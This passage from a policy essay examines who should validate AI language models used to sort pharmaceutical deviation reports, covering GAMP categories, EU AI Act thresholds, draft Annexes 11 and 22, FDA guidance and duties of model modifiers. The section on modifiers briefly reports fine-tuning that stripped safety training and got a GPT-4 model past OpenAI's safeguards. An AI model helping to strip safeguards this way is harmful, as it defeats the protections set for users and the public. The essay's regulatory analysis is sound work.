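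The bottom tier has a different weakness. A ten-line script that sends a report to the model and saves the answer is custom code, so it shares a category with a fine-tuned model. Classifying by component limits the extra work, because the company can test ten lines in a morning. But an outsider can learn very little about the degree of modification from the label "category 5".

### Is a hosted model infrastructure or a product?

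The model itself arguably belongs in category 1, alongside operating systems and databases. It is general-purpose, thousands of firms build on it, and it has no business function until someone applies it to a task. GAMP puts spreadsheet packages in the same category.

The analogy fails because the sorter's logic is inside the model, whereas a spreadsheet's logic is in the formula the user writes. A chemist writes that formula and the package only does the arithmetic, but the manufacturer using the sorter writes a short description of the job and relies on the model to distinguish a cleaning failure from a clerical slip. Qualifying the model as infrastructure would mean recording its name, version and settings and showing that it responds, but nobody would have tested the part that makes the decision. A better precedent is McDowall's help-desk tool, which needed validation once a company relied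 on it for regulated records.

The model is therefore a product, and what it runs on is infrastructure. TechnoLynx lists the graphics processors, their drivers and the model's software environment as category 1, and warns that a model validated on one hardware configuration is not automatically valid on another. A manufacturer that runs an open-weight model can act on that warning. A customer of a hosted model usually cannot see which machines answer its requests, so it has to get the assurance by contract. EY says that service agreements for cloud-hosted models must cover data integrity, uptime and notification of changes. Hosting thus shifts some category 1 work to the supplier without lowering the model's tier.

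### The European Commission's one-third threshold

The closest thing in law to view one is the European Union's one-third threshold, above which a modifier generally becomes the model's provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a formula for estimating the training compute of large language models of the usual dense design:

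C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the number of arithmetic operations, P is the number of parameters (the weights) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) on which the model trains. The 6 is the sum of about two operations per parameter to run each token through the model and about four more to calculate the corrections to the weights.

Take a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, and a manufacturer that fine-tunes it on 10 million.

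| Quantity | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Threshold | One third of the original | 2.1 × 10^24 |
| Fine-tuning | 6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^7 | 4.2 × 10^18 |

The fine-tuning comes to two millionths of the threshold. The number of parameters is the same on both sides of the comparison and cancels out, so the test is whether the new tokens exceed a third of the old ones, or 5 trillion here. At 500 tokens a report, the manufacturer would need 10 billion deviation reports to reach the threshold, and it has used 20,000. At the peak speed and 50% utilisation that the Commission assumes for Nvidia's H100 chips, 32 of them would finish this fine-tuning in under five minutes but would take about four years to reach the threshold.

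The European Commission calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking" and says training compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. It chose a relative threshold to treat large and small models alike, because training on the same new data takes more compute on a larger model. An earlier draft set a fixed threshold of about 3 × 10^21 operations, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. The manufacturer would have been far below even that threshold, which is about 1/700 of the one in this example.

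A modifier that cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute uses a substitute threshold. This is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations (a third of 10^25) for models with systemic risk, the AI Act's class for the most capable models, and about 3.3 × 10^22 for the rest. The 70-billion-parameter model took less than 10^25 operations to train, so the lower threshold applies unless the Commission has designated the model as a systemic risk. That threshold is about a sixty-third of the true one, so a large modifier has good reason to ask the developer for the training compute. The 10^25 figure may change. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review of it among the Commission's priorities for 2026, although the July 2026 amendments to the act did not change the article that contains it.

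Besides documenting its own changes, a modifier above the threshold needs a copyright policy and a public summary of training content, both covering only the data it added. If it is based outside the EU, it must appoint a representative there. A modifier of a model with systemic risk must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce those risks itself, because the Commission thinks the original developer could not have foreseen the effects of such a large modification. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026. Its guidelines explain how it will enforce the act but are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively.

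In principle, this rule puts view one into policy, because duties depend on the size of the change, measured in training compute. But it has only two tiers, and almost everyone is in the lower one. System prompts, retrieval and scaffolds use no training compute, so they can never cross the threshold. The measure also ignores what the training data contains, although experiments have found that small fine-tunes can change a model's behaviour considerably. The rule determines who must describe a model to regulators and downstream firms, so it doesn't help a drug company decide how many test reports it needs.

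When a customer fine-tunes a hosted model, it can be unclear who modified it, because the developer keeps the weights. The Commission would decide such cases individually and says that control over the weights may be an important factor. The developer might therefore count as the modifier of a model that the mapping above treats as the customer's category 5 component.

For modifications below the threshold, the guidelines do not specify who must keep the documentation accurate. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) interprets them as leaving this to the original developer, even for changes someone else made. The law firm notes that fine-tuning on new data can produce different biases and risks, and that the act does not require the modifier to report anything to the developer. It advises developers to require such reports by contract, along with audit rights and an indemnity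 against fines. It also notes that the guidelines leave open whether a series of small modifications should be counted together. GAMP handles this better, since a laboratory that adds a macro to a vendor's product is responsible for that macro, however short.

### Articles 25 and 26 of the AI Act

The compute threshold applies to models. The AI Act has separate rules for systems, which apply in full only to "high-risk" ones. A system is high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside conformity assessment. It is also generally high-risk if its purpose falls within listed areas such as employment, education or critical infrastructure. Software that sorts deviation reports at a drug plant probably fits neither description, so most of the manufacturer's duties for it would come from GMP rules. The act is still worth examining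 as a model because its drafters also had to decide how to divide the work.

Neither article applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed areas and until 2 August 2028 for those covered by product law.

Article 26 (amended text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*) requires the deployer of a high-risk system to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and make sure that any input data under its control is relevant and representative. The deployer must also keep logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. None of these duties depends on how much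 the deployer has modified the system.

Article 25 determines when a deployer, or anyone else, becomes the provider and takes on the much heavier duties of that role, including the conformity assessment. There are three triggers:

- putting one's own name or trademark on a high-risk system;
- making a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system that remains high-risk;
- changing the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

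Only the substantial-modification trigger resembles view one, but it does not measure the size of a change. A change is substantial if the original conformity assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose the provider had assessed. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, applies this test to a retailer's software for ranking job applicants. The personnel department uses the vendor's configuration screen to adjust the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. It has not changed the code or training data, but the system's risks may have shifted. Whether the modification is substantial depends partly on how broadly the vendor drew its original assessment, so the vendor can influence in advance how much of the assurance work falls to its customers.

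Schnurr also suggests a list of changes that can alter a system's risks. It includes fine-tuning, "revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities", new tools, altered safety filters and changes to human oversight. In the GAMP mapping, these would fall into categories 4 and 5, except for changes to human oversight, which would have no software category.

The Omnibus strengthened the new provider's right to help from the original provider, which must now supply adequate technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A separate paragraph requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and whoever supplies components for it. That paragraph now names AI models. MLex, in *EU lawmakers set to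 agree on tighter value chain duties*, described this change as extending the duty to cooperate to developers of general-purpose models. Breaches of either paragraph can bring fines. The exemption appears only in the first paragraph, and the guidelines that the Commission must issue on Articles 25 and 26 should explain how the two interact.

The change-of-purpose trigger fits view one worst. Schnurr describes a company that licenses a general-purpose chat system and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool puts a job description and a batch of CVs into a prewritten prompt and returns a ranked shortlist. The company has not changed the model, but it becomes the provider of a high-risk system because of the tool's purpose. If personnel staff instead summarise CVs with the chat system but rank the candidates themselves, Schnurr finds it unclear whether the trigger applies. The company can therefore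 take on a provider's full duties by using a text template, which the mapping puts in category 4. Another firm could fine-tune the same model for months to catalogue spare parts, which would put it in category 5, without taking on any of those duties.

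## View two: whoever puts a system to use must validate it for that use

Under the AI Act, a company that builds a recruiting tool from a text template can take on a provider's full duties without changing the model, because those duties depend on the tool's purpose. The second view applies this principle generally, so whoever puts a system to use must show that it works for that use, whether they retrained the model, wrote a prompt for it or left it unchanged.

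### Why no supplier can validate in advance

Validation tests a system against an intended use, so it cannot start until someone has a use in mind. The developer of a language model doesn't have a particular plant's reports or fault categories, and doesn't know how many errors that plant can accept. Wakeham's dismissal of "prevalidated" systems fits this reasoning.

The company also has to define the use narrowly. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, argues that "deviation management" is too broad to count as a use. A system that works out the probable root cause from similar closed deviations needs different and much more extensive evidence than one that finds those records and summarises them for an investigator, even if both run on the same model.

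A second reason is how regulators define a computerised system. The glossary to PIC/S's draft Annex 11 includes the trained people who perform a function, and the procedures they follow, in the system along with the hardware and software. A software supplier therefore delivers only one part of what the drug company must validate. Two plants that use the same software are running different systems if reviewers at one read every report and reviewers at the other approve whatever the sorter suggests.

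The view also has supporters outside the industry. Wang (2026) argues in *Final Authority in AI Governance* that when AI takes an action inside an organisation, such as changing a production system, the final say should belong to the organisation that authorises the action and bears the consequences. The developer knows the model best but may know nothing about the local rules, contracts or chain of approval. Developers would keep a strong role in testing the most capable models and holding back dangerous ones. However, Wang's argument is about who should decide, and a company can be the right one to decide without being able to test the model.

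### The regulated user in draft Annex 11

In July 2025 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and PIC/S, a cooperation scheme for medicines inspectorates with members well beyond the European Union, put a revised Annex 11 out for comment. The 2011 version still applies, but the draft's section on suppliers is the clearest official statement of view two. Under the draft, a drug company that relies on a vendor's qualification of a system "remains fully responsible" for that work.

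The company may still use some or all of the vendor's evidence, but it must review the documents and authorise their use. It must also check that they cover the version it has installed and that, as they stand, they support GMP and its own processes. If they fail either check, the company repeats some or all of the testing. A developer's system card for a language model might cover the installed version, if the developer has not updated the model since publishing the card. It would almost certainly fail the second check, because it contains no tests on the company's process.

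The company must also write requirements for the functions it relies on, whether it wrote the software, bought it off the shelf or rents it as a service. A vendor can draft these requirements, but the company must check, correct and take ownership of them. So a manufacturer that uses a hosted model unmodified still has to write down what it expects the model to do, or review and adopt a description someone else wrote.

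How much validation a system needs would depend on its intended use and the potential risks to product quality, patient safety and data integrity. The clause that sets this rule does not mention how far the software has been modified, but modification matters elsewhere in the draft. The company must document its chosen configuration, and complexity and novelty affect how detailed its requirements should be. Validation must cover standard, configured and custom functions, so the draft keeps GAMP's distinctions but does not exempt standard functions.

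PIC/S also sets out how a company can meet this responsibility when a supplier has done the work. Depending on the risk, the company should audit the supplier or assess it thoroughly. The documents must be accessible from the company's own site, and someone must be able to explain them there, with the supplier's help if necessary. For a service provider, the contract should cover:

- the conditions for audits;
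- support during regulatory inspections;
- the reporting of incidents and quality problems;
- the release of new versions, and the customer's chance to test them first.

These clauses bind the drug company, so they do not oblige a model developer with thousands of other customers to sign such a contract. If the drug company cannot get one, it has to find another supplier or another way to control the risk.

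### Draft Annex 22 and the exclusion of language models

Annex 11 covers all kinds of software. PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a draft from the same month, adds rules for AI models that learned their function from data. It applies to models in critical uses, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. These models must be both static, so they do not keep learning during use, and deterministic, so identical inputs give identical outputs.

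The draft explicitly excludes generative AI and large language models from critical uses. The exclusion covers the whole class, so it would apply even if a manufacturer ran an open-weight model on its own machines with frozen weights and no random sampling, a setup that might give the same answer every time. The manufacturer may use a language model for other purposes if qualified staff take responsibility for checking that its outputs are suitable, which the draft calls "human-in-the-loop".

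The deviation sorter could be "critical" in one use and not in another, even with the same weights and prompt. If it decides when somebody looks at a contaminated tank, it very probably has a direct impact on product quality, and the draft would rule out a language model. If a specialist reads every report on the day it arrives and the sorter only suggests a label for the archive, the company has a fair case that the use is not critical.

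For the models it permits, the draft turns view two into practical requirements. An expert in the process, not in AI, is responsible for describing the intended use in detail, including common and rare variations in the input. The company divides those inputs into subgroups where relevant, for example by site, equipment or severity of defect. The expert then sets the pass marks before testing begins, and the model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces. The company must keep and review documentation of all this even when a supplier trained and tested the model. Drapeau points out that most organisations have never measured the error rate of the human process they want to automate, so many would have to start by testing their own staff.

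Two clauses of Europe's draft Annex 22 let a company test a model less if it oversees the people reviewing the model's output more closely. Sachin Bhandari of TrustBridge Compliance, who advises drug companies, describes this exchange in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. If the model only informs a decision that a person makes, and the company has cut back its testing, clause 3.3 requires the company to write the operator's responsibility into the intended use and to monitor the operator's training and consistency as it would for any manual process. Clause 10.5 requires records of the reviews. It may also require a check of every output, depending on how critical the process is and how little testing the model had. In Bhandari's experience, the monitoring is harder than the testing, because most teams have far more practice at testing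 software than at showing that a person reviews consistently.

A little arithmetic shows what the monitoring has to establish. Let *m* be the share of serious deviations that the model rates too low, and *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches. The share that gets past both is:

missed = m × (1 − c)

Suppose that staff working without the model miss 4% of serious deviations. A model that misses 10% (*m*) is good enough only if the reviewer catches at least 60% of its misses (*c*), since 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.04. A company that does little to measure *m* therefore needs a very good estimate of *c*. That estimate depends on the model as well as the reviewer, because reviewers catch fewer errors when the errors look reasonable.

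### Where the two drafts stand

The consultation on Annex 22 ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025. In its *Submission of comments on Annex 22 Artificial Intelligence*, ISPE, the publisher of GAMP, asked the drafters to make clear that the ordinary principles of quality risk management apply to AI. Annex 22 drew about 1,300 comments, according to EMA's notes of a February meeting with industry associations (EMA, 2026). At the meeting, the associations asked regulators to allow language models in critical uses under a robust risk-based framework. The regulators took no position, but said that ultimate responsibility for compliance lies with the companies and that very detailed rules may not be feasible.

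Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*, reports from a talk by EMA's Brendan Cuddy that EMA had finished reviewing the comments on Annex 22 by April 2026. A main theme was that the annex should require each use of a technology to be judged by its risks and controls, rather than ban the technology outright. Annex 11 was further behind. Some 2,900 comments had been sorted but not yet reviewed in detail.

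EMA then held a two-day workshop on whether "guardrails", meaning controls that prevent, detect or contain a model's errors, could make generative AI acceptable. The first day, 30 June, was open, and the drafting group met in private on 1 July. In its *Good manufacturing practice* workshop notice, EMA asked whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough, and what risks arise when the guardrails are outside the manufacturer's direct control. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists industry bodies as leading all six topics on the open day. Martin Heitmann, one of the leaders of ISPE's AI guide, was assigned the session on validation. EMA expected to produce a report of the experts' input.

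Drapeau takes the workshop as a sign that the exclusion may soften, though he says this is his own inference. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets the fourth quarter of 2026 as the target for sending the final text of both annexes to the European Commission, so publication could come later. Annex 22 was still a consultation draft on 4 November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online. Neither annex appears to have been published in final form by early December.

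The dispute in the consultation is over which uses to permit, so the outcome matters a great deal to anyone who wants a language model to make quality decisions. It matters less for how developers and deployers divide the work, because the requests EMA recorded from industry did not include moving responsibility to the model's developer.

### The FDA's credibility assessment and a warning letter

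The FDA reached a similar position without excluding any technology. In January 2025 it published draft guidance on AI models whose output supports regulatory decisions about drugs. Faegre Drinker's *FDA Issues Detailed Guidance for Biopharma Industry* (2025) sets out the seven steps a company follows to establish a model's "credibility" for a particular context of use, which means the model's role and scope in answering one question. According to Drapeau, the guidance was still a draft in August 2026. EMA (2026) also calls FDA guidance in this field a draft in its notes of a June meeting.

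The deviation sorter probably falls outside the guidance because its output goes to the company's own staff, but it still illustrates how the steps work.

| Step | Applied to the deviation sorter |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the question | Which new reports need a person's attention today? |
| 2. Define the context of use | The model rates urgency from the report's text. Staff read urgent reports the same day and the rest within a week |
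| 3. Assess the model risk | Influence is high, because nothing else sets the order. The consequence is serious, because a dirty tank could stay in use for a week |
| 4. Plan how to establish credibility | Choose past reports and an acceptable error rate, and describe the model and its training data |
| 5. Carry out the plan | Run the sorter on the chosen reports |
| 6. Document the results | Record the errors and any departures from the plan |
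| 7. Decide whether the model is adequate | If it makes too many errors, change the model or reduce its influence |

Step 3 serves the same purpose as the category number in view one. The company rates the model's influence by comparing its output with the other evidence available, and it rates the consequence by the harm a wrong decision could do. Neither rating depends on how much anyone has modified the model. In step 7, the company might reduce the model's influence by having a person skim every report on the day it arrives. This resembles the European trade-off, in which people do more work so that the company can rely less on the model.

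The FDA has also held a drug maker responsible for how it used AI. In April 2026, Drapeau reports, the agency sent the company a warning letter with a separate subsection on inappropriate use of AI. The company had put AI-generated specifications and master production records (the standing instructions for making each batch) into use without adequate review by its quality unit. The FDA cited 21 CFR 211.22(c), a rule that long predates language models and makes the quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting such documents.

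The letter is good evidence for one half of view two, that using AI did not reduce the company's responsibility for what it approved. It is weaker evidence for the other half, the duty to validate, because the fault the FDA named was missing review. A quality unit that had read the specifications properly might have met the review requirement without testing the model.

### Qualifying the person, system, version and use together

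If the people are part of the system, the company has to test them with it. Drapeau takes his method from the manufacture of sterile drugs. In an aseptic process simulation, or "media fill", operators run the real filling line with a nutrient medium in place of the drug and carry out all the interventions that production requires. Any microbes that get in will grow in the medium. The test covers the operators and their environment together, so neither a clean room nor a skilled operator is enough to pass it. Drapeau has seen a media fill fail because of an operator's technique when nothing was wrong with the equipment.

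He would treat AI the same way. The company first has to establish that the system is capable of the task, because training reviewers cannot make up for a model that is wrong for the job. It then qualifies a specific person to use a specific version of the system for a specific purpose, against criteria it set in advance. A certificate for completing a course in generative AI is not evidence of any of this. If the person's role, the system, the version or the purpose changes, the company reassesses the qualification.

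This would generate a lot of records. A plant with 12 reviewers, three uses and four model versions a year would have 12 × 3 × 4 = 144 combinations to consider. Drapeau asks for reassessment, not a full repeat, each time, so many of the reassessments could be brief, but somebody still has to decide which ones. He argues from analogy and offers no results from a plant that has tried the proposal. Its merit is that drug companies already know how to run and document this kind of test, and inspectors know how to read the records.

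This view divides the work unevenly. The developer's documentation can support the company's case, but the company makes the case and signs it. Drapeau's reason is that only a person can sign for the result, even when a model shares the work.

### A sterile-site classifier at a packaging site

Bhandari gives an example of why the place of use matters. A European client of his had built an AI tool to classify deviations. The tool read an incident description, asked the person reporting it a few questions, and proposed a risk level and content for the corrective action. The quality team approved each classification, and each looked reasonable.

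During a periodic review, Bhandari and the client compared the classifications by site. The tool had rated every deviation from one site as medium or low, though some should have been high-risk. It had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products, while this site did packaging. The tool relied on words from its training data, such as "sterile", and gave a low or medium rating when they were absent.

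Nobody had changed the model between the two sites, so under view one the company had no new modification to assess, and the tiers would have required no extra work at the point where the tool went wrong. But several clauses of draft Annex 22 would have required the company to treat each site as a subgroup where relevant, include every subgroup in the test data and monitor whether new inputs still fell within the intended use. The client's change control now requires a formal change and an assessment before the tool is used at a site whose data it was not trained on.

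The comparison across months worked because it could detect a pattern that no single report contained. If one in five deviations is high-risk at the packaging site, as elsewhere, the chance that 40 reports in a row from that site have no high rating is 0.8^40, or about 1 in 7,500. A reviewer reading just one of those reports would see only an ordinary medium-risk deviation. Someone still had to reread the reports, because packaging might really be less risky and the pattern alone doesn't prove an error.

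This is one consultant's account of an unnamed client, without figures, and the tool had been trained on data from a single site. A foundation model is trained on plenty of text about packaging, so it would be less likely to fail for lack of vocabulary. But a manufacturer could recreate the fault by filling the system prompt with examples from a sterile plant, or by limiting retrieval to that plant's records, and the developer would have no way of noticing.

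### Errors that look reasonable

The packaging case also counts against view two, because the client had qualified people reviewing the tool's classifications, and they passed every wrong one. Drapeau concedes that human review has this weakness in general. An operator in a clean room can watch the process as it happens, but a reviewer sees only a finished text, which sounds as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer over one's own judgement, makes this worse.

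He replies that the company should test reviewers on specific failures instead of telling them to be careful. It would plant known errors among real outputs and see whether the reviewer finds them under realistic time pressure. The errors might include an invented reference, an unsupported causal claim, an altered fact, or an answer outside the intended use. This would let the company measure *c*, at least for the errors it thought to plant.

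The packaging error would probably not have been among them. A test of this kind measures how well people catch failures that the company already knows about, and the client learned of this one only by looking at a few months of results together. Bhandari's remedy of tracking trends in outputs by site would catch some of the errors such a test misses, but only after the fact, when some of the affected products may already have left the factory. The two remedies complement each other, but neither writer gives figures for how many errors remain after both. Without those figures, we cannot tell whether view two relies too heavily on human review.

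### Deployers that cannot test

A company can be fully responsible for a model and still lack the means to examine it. In its fourth step, the FDA asks for a description of the model's architecture and training data, which a customer of a hosted model usually does not have. Drapeau finds the same problem with several controls in draft Annex 22 when he applies them to language models. The user cannot prove that its test cases were absent from the training data, and it may not see when the vendor changes the model.

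Two of the draft's controls fail for language models for technical reasons. The draft calls for a record of which input features led to each classification. Standard methods can estimate each feature's contribution in a small classifier, but a language model asked to explain its answer produces more text, which may have little to do with the computation behind that answer. The draft also suggests that a model flag cases as "undecided" when its confidence is low. But a language model's probabilities describe which word is likely to come next, and a fluent false statement can be given a high probability.

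Holders of view two can answer that the most important test, counting the system's errors on past reports, needs no access to the inside of the model. Statistics limit what a small firm can learn this way, however. If a sorter handles *n* serious reports without a miss, the highest miss rate *p* that is still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, satisfies:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For 50 serious reports, *p* is about 6%. To show that the sorter misses less than the 4% that staff miss, the firm would need to test it on 74 serious reports without an error. Draft Annex 22 also asks for enough test data in each subgroup. If a packaging line had only six serious reports on file, even a perfect score could not rule out miss rates below 39%.

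Draft Annex 11 requires users to establish and approve their own requirements for a system. ISPE commented that, even for firms that can do this work, it may needlessly duplicate vendor documents that already define the system well. PIC/S's draft partly addresses this objection by letting the vendor write the document and the user adopt it. The user of an ordinary laboratory system may then have little to do beyond reading that document carefully. A language model vendor's documents do not describe the customer's task, so the customer's own requirements would duplicate less.

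The remaining reply is that a company unable to gather enough evidence should give the model less to do. The packaging line with six serious reports could let the sorter suggest labels while a person reads every report, and collect corrected examples until it has enough for a proper test. This is consistent with both the FDA's seventh step and the European trade. But the firms least able to test a model would then save the least labour by using it, even if the model is very good and its developer has tested it thoroughly.

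## View three: duties should follow control and information

Under the third view, each assurance task would go to whoever has the access and knowledge to do it and enough leverage to act on the result. For example, only the developer of a hosted model can check whether a manufacturer's test reports were in the training data, so the developer would do that check.

Much of view two still applies to the deviation sorter, and the manufacturer still counts the errors. The developer's position changes more. It would owe its share of the work whether or not a customer asked for it, instead of taking on duties only by contract, and it would owe part of that work to people who are not customers.

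### Access, capability and opportunity

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of the rule. It is a voluntary guide from the University of California, Berkeley, written mainly for developers of the largest models. Under the guide, an organisation should take on a risk-management task if it has enough information or capability to act constructively, could develop that capability, or is much better placed than others in the chain.

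Developers therefore do the testing that requires direct access to the model or its training data, such as tests for dangerous capabilities. They also identify foreseeable misuse, take precautions against it, and tell the firms that build on the model about risks and incidents, including near misses. Those firms define the context of their application and manage its risks. A firm that substantially fine-tunes a model should also consider following the developers' guidance, for example on documenting the training data it added.

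Deployers also have to pass information back to developers. If the sorter starts inventing batch numbers, the manufacturer should tell the developer, which, unlike any single customer, can then warn thousands of others.

The rule allows duties to overlap, since two firms can be capable of the same task. Overlap is safer than a gap, but the rule does not settle who goes first or who pays. Without the phrase about developing capability, a firm could avoid a duty by not finding out. Reed and colleagues describe this incentive in existing regulation, where a firm that monitors its AI closely collects evidence against itself, while one that barely monitors can plausibly plead ignorance.

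Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, would allocate responsibility according to each party's contribution to a risk, its knowledge, its control and its capacity to prevent harm. The regulated firm would remain primarily responsible, so their version of view three adds duties for developers without removing the deployer's. They argue that the firm at the end of the chain may not know about a risk because a supplier keeps it confidential or has not noticed it, or because it arises only when components from different suppliers interact. An audit can uncover only what the supplier knows, and a risk from interacting components is likely to be found only by testing the whole system.

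British financial regulation, unlike GMP, may soon apply directly to AI providers. Reed and colleagues expected the UK to designate major AI providers as "critical third parties" by the end of 2026. Designation would give these providers governance duties similar to those of the banks that rely on them.

### Hazards without an intended use

Validation starts from an intended use, and some of the worst things a model could do fall outside any intended use. If a person asks a model for help with a nerve agent, no quality department has written requirements for that use and no inspector will review it. Even if every company that builds on the model validated its own system perfectly, the model might still help that person.

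The model behind the sorter may also be good at finding security flaws in software, and that capability is in the weights whether or not a deployer wants it. The manufacturer has no reason to test for it, and outsiders have little opportunity to exploit it through a tool that only accepts deviation reports. But the developer sells the same model to others. Even a well-meaning security firm could fine-tune it to find flaws in clients' software and so produce a better tool for attackers.

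A developer that releases a model's weights loses its remaining control over the model. Anyone can copy the weights, remove the safeguards and run the model on a private machine. Barrett and colleagues point out that a developer can no longer decommission the systems other people build with its weights once it has published them or let them leak.

GMP has no counterpart to any of this because its rules are written for a regulated user at the point of use, with a quality unit and a licence that can be revoked. No rule has been needed about who may obtain laboratory software, because a stolen copy of the program that runs a pH meter is useful only for measuring pH.

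There is also an economic argument for giving the duty to the developer. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, appeal to the principle of the least-cost avoider, which assigns the duty to whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. One developer can build a safeguard at the source, so that a thousand downstream firms don't each have to build their own. That is persuasive for weapons advice, but the manufacturer can most cheaply prevent the misfiling of a report about residue in a tank. The principle therefore supports dividing the work by type of hazard, not moving all of it to the developer.

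Williams and colleagues found verifiable cases of harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce". They suggest this may be because it is hard to prove that a modification caused a particular harm, and because journalists tend to report misuse without asking which model was involved. The case for developer duties therefore rests more on what models have done in experiments than on documented harm.

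### Three ways to regulate modifiers

Williams and colleagues focus on the firms in the middle, which change a model after the developer has tested it. They leave out firms that use a model as supplied.

A modifier can raise risk by weakening a model's safeguards or by making the model more capable, which tools and scaffolds can do without changing the weights. Researchers have removed safety training from models at low cost while keeping most of their abilities. Others fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's service until it acted on harmful instructions, and got past the checks on both the training data and the model's outputs. A firm can also weaken safeguards by accident and may be unable to detect the damage. If it has access only through the developer's service, it may also be unable to repair it. The developer cannot predict every change its customers will make.

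Governments have three options, which they can combine:

| Option | Examples | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate modifiers | Make them register, test the modified model and replace damaged safeguards | Brings in thousands of firms, many of them small. Enforcement is hard, and modifiers may lack the access they need to comply |
| Regulate developers | Make them vet customers, monitor fine-tuning and restrict some changes | The regulator cannot act against a harmful modifier. Developers may restrict too much, and many of the measures fail for open weights |
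| Add no new rules | Clarify negligence law and publish voluntary guidance | Courts develop the law slowly and act after the harm. Firms may ignore guidance |

If thousands of modifiers had to write safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough for its setting), there might not be enough experts to write them or enough officials to read them properly. If the rules covered only developers, a developer could set up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning that the parent company was not allowed to do. A victim who sues for negligence has to prove a lack of reasonable care, even though the developer holds most of the evidence.

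Williams and colleagues conclude that rules on developers will be necessary and should require them to consider how others might modify their models. Governments should also issue guidance to developers and modifiers, and investigate whether modified models are causing harm. If they are, targeted rules for some modifiers may also be justified.

The rules they sketch would cover a modifier only if the law already regulates the original model. The modifier must also have knowingly made a significant change to the safeguards, or have another reason to believe the change could create an unacceptable risk. It would then have to register with the authority and show either that the risk is acceptable or that it has taken effective measures against the risk.

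Suppose the sorter's model keeps refusing to process reports about bacterial contamination, and the manufacturer fine-tunes the refusals away. The manufacturer would probably acquire these duties, even if it used only a few hundred examples. It probably would not acquire them if it trained the model on fault categories and left the safeguards alone. Heavy use of computing could count as a reason for concern, but Williams and colleagues would set the threshold high at first, perhaps at a tenth of the amount that brings an original model under regulation. If that amount were 10^25 operations, a modifier would reach the threshold at 10^24. The fine-tuning run worked out under view one used 4.2 × 10^18, about 1/240,000 of the threshold.

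The word "knowingly" is the weak point. A manufacturer that damaged a safeguard by accident and never tested for it would have no reason to suspect a problem, so the rules would not cover it. The developer would have to catch the fault, which is possible for a hosted model and very unlikely for an open one.

### Generic drugs, aircraft and explosives

Williams and colleagues also look at how other industries handle changes to someone else's product. Their pharmaceutical example concerns medicines themselves, not the software used to make them. A company that copies a brand-name drug must show regulators that its version is equivalent. The FDA's criteria include having the same active ingredient, dosage form and strength. The EU and UK sort changes to a licensed drug by risk. A company can make a minor change and notify the regulator, but it needs approval before making one that could affect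 safety, quality or efficacy.

Aviation works similarly. A company that wants to add winglets to a certified aircraft needs a supplemental type certificate, which requires it to test how the winglets affect the whole aircraft. If the company fundamentally redesigns the flight-control software, the aviation authority may treat the result as a new aircraft.

By analogy, AI rules could require a modifier to show that its model still meets the original's safety benchmarks, with a fuller review for major changes. Both industries sort changes by their possible effects, which is a better basis than the effort spent making them. But both start from an original that a regulator has examined and approved. The AI laws described below require documentation and reporting but not approval before release, so a modifier would have no official baseline to match. A tablet also has a fairly short list of properties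 that matter, while two AI models can score the same on a benchmark and still behave differently on other tasks.

Chemical regulation is a better precedent for hazards that aren't tied to an intended use. EU law requires sellers of certain explosives ingredients, such as ammonium nitrate, to check that a buyer has a legitimate purpose and to report suspicious transactions. American makers of food additives must supply directions that keep food producers within safe limits. These sellers don't control what happens after the sale, so the law makes them use the influence they have when they sell. Their duties are much closer than anything in GAMP to those view three would give AI developers.

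### Testing the original and the modified model side by side

Assigning a duty by control requires establishing which party caused a fault. Hacker and Holweg propose "federated compliance", in which the developer tests the original model on standard benchmarks and the modifier tests its own version in the setting where people will use it. The modifier also runs the same tests on both models and compares the results.

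They give the example of an insurer's chatbot that runs on a modified model and assesses who is eligible for car insurance. If the chatbot discriminates against some customers and the original model does too, the developer is ultimately responsible. If only the modified model discriminates, whoever modified it is responsible. If both the developer and the modifier contributed to a harm, both may be liable.

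The comparison is easy to run on the sorter if the manufacturer can still use the original model. Say it puts 200 serious past reports through both versions. Both misfile the same 6, the original alone misfiles another 4, and the fine-tuned version alone misfiles another 16. If fine-tuning had made no difference, each of the 20 disagreements would be equally likely to go either way. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 16 to 4 would be:

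2 × (4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2^20 ≈ 1.2%

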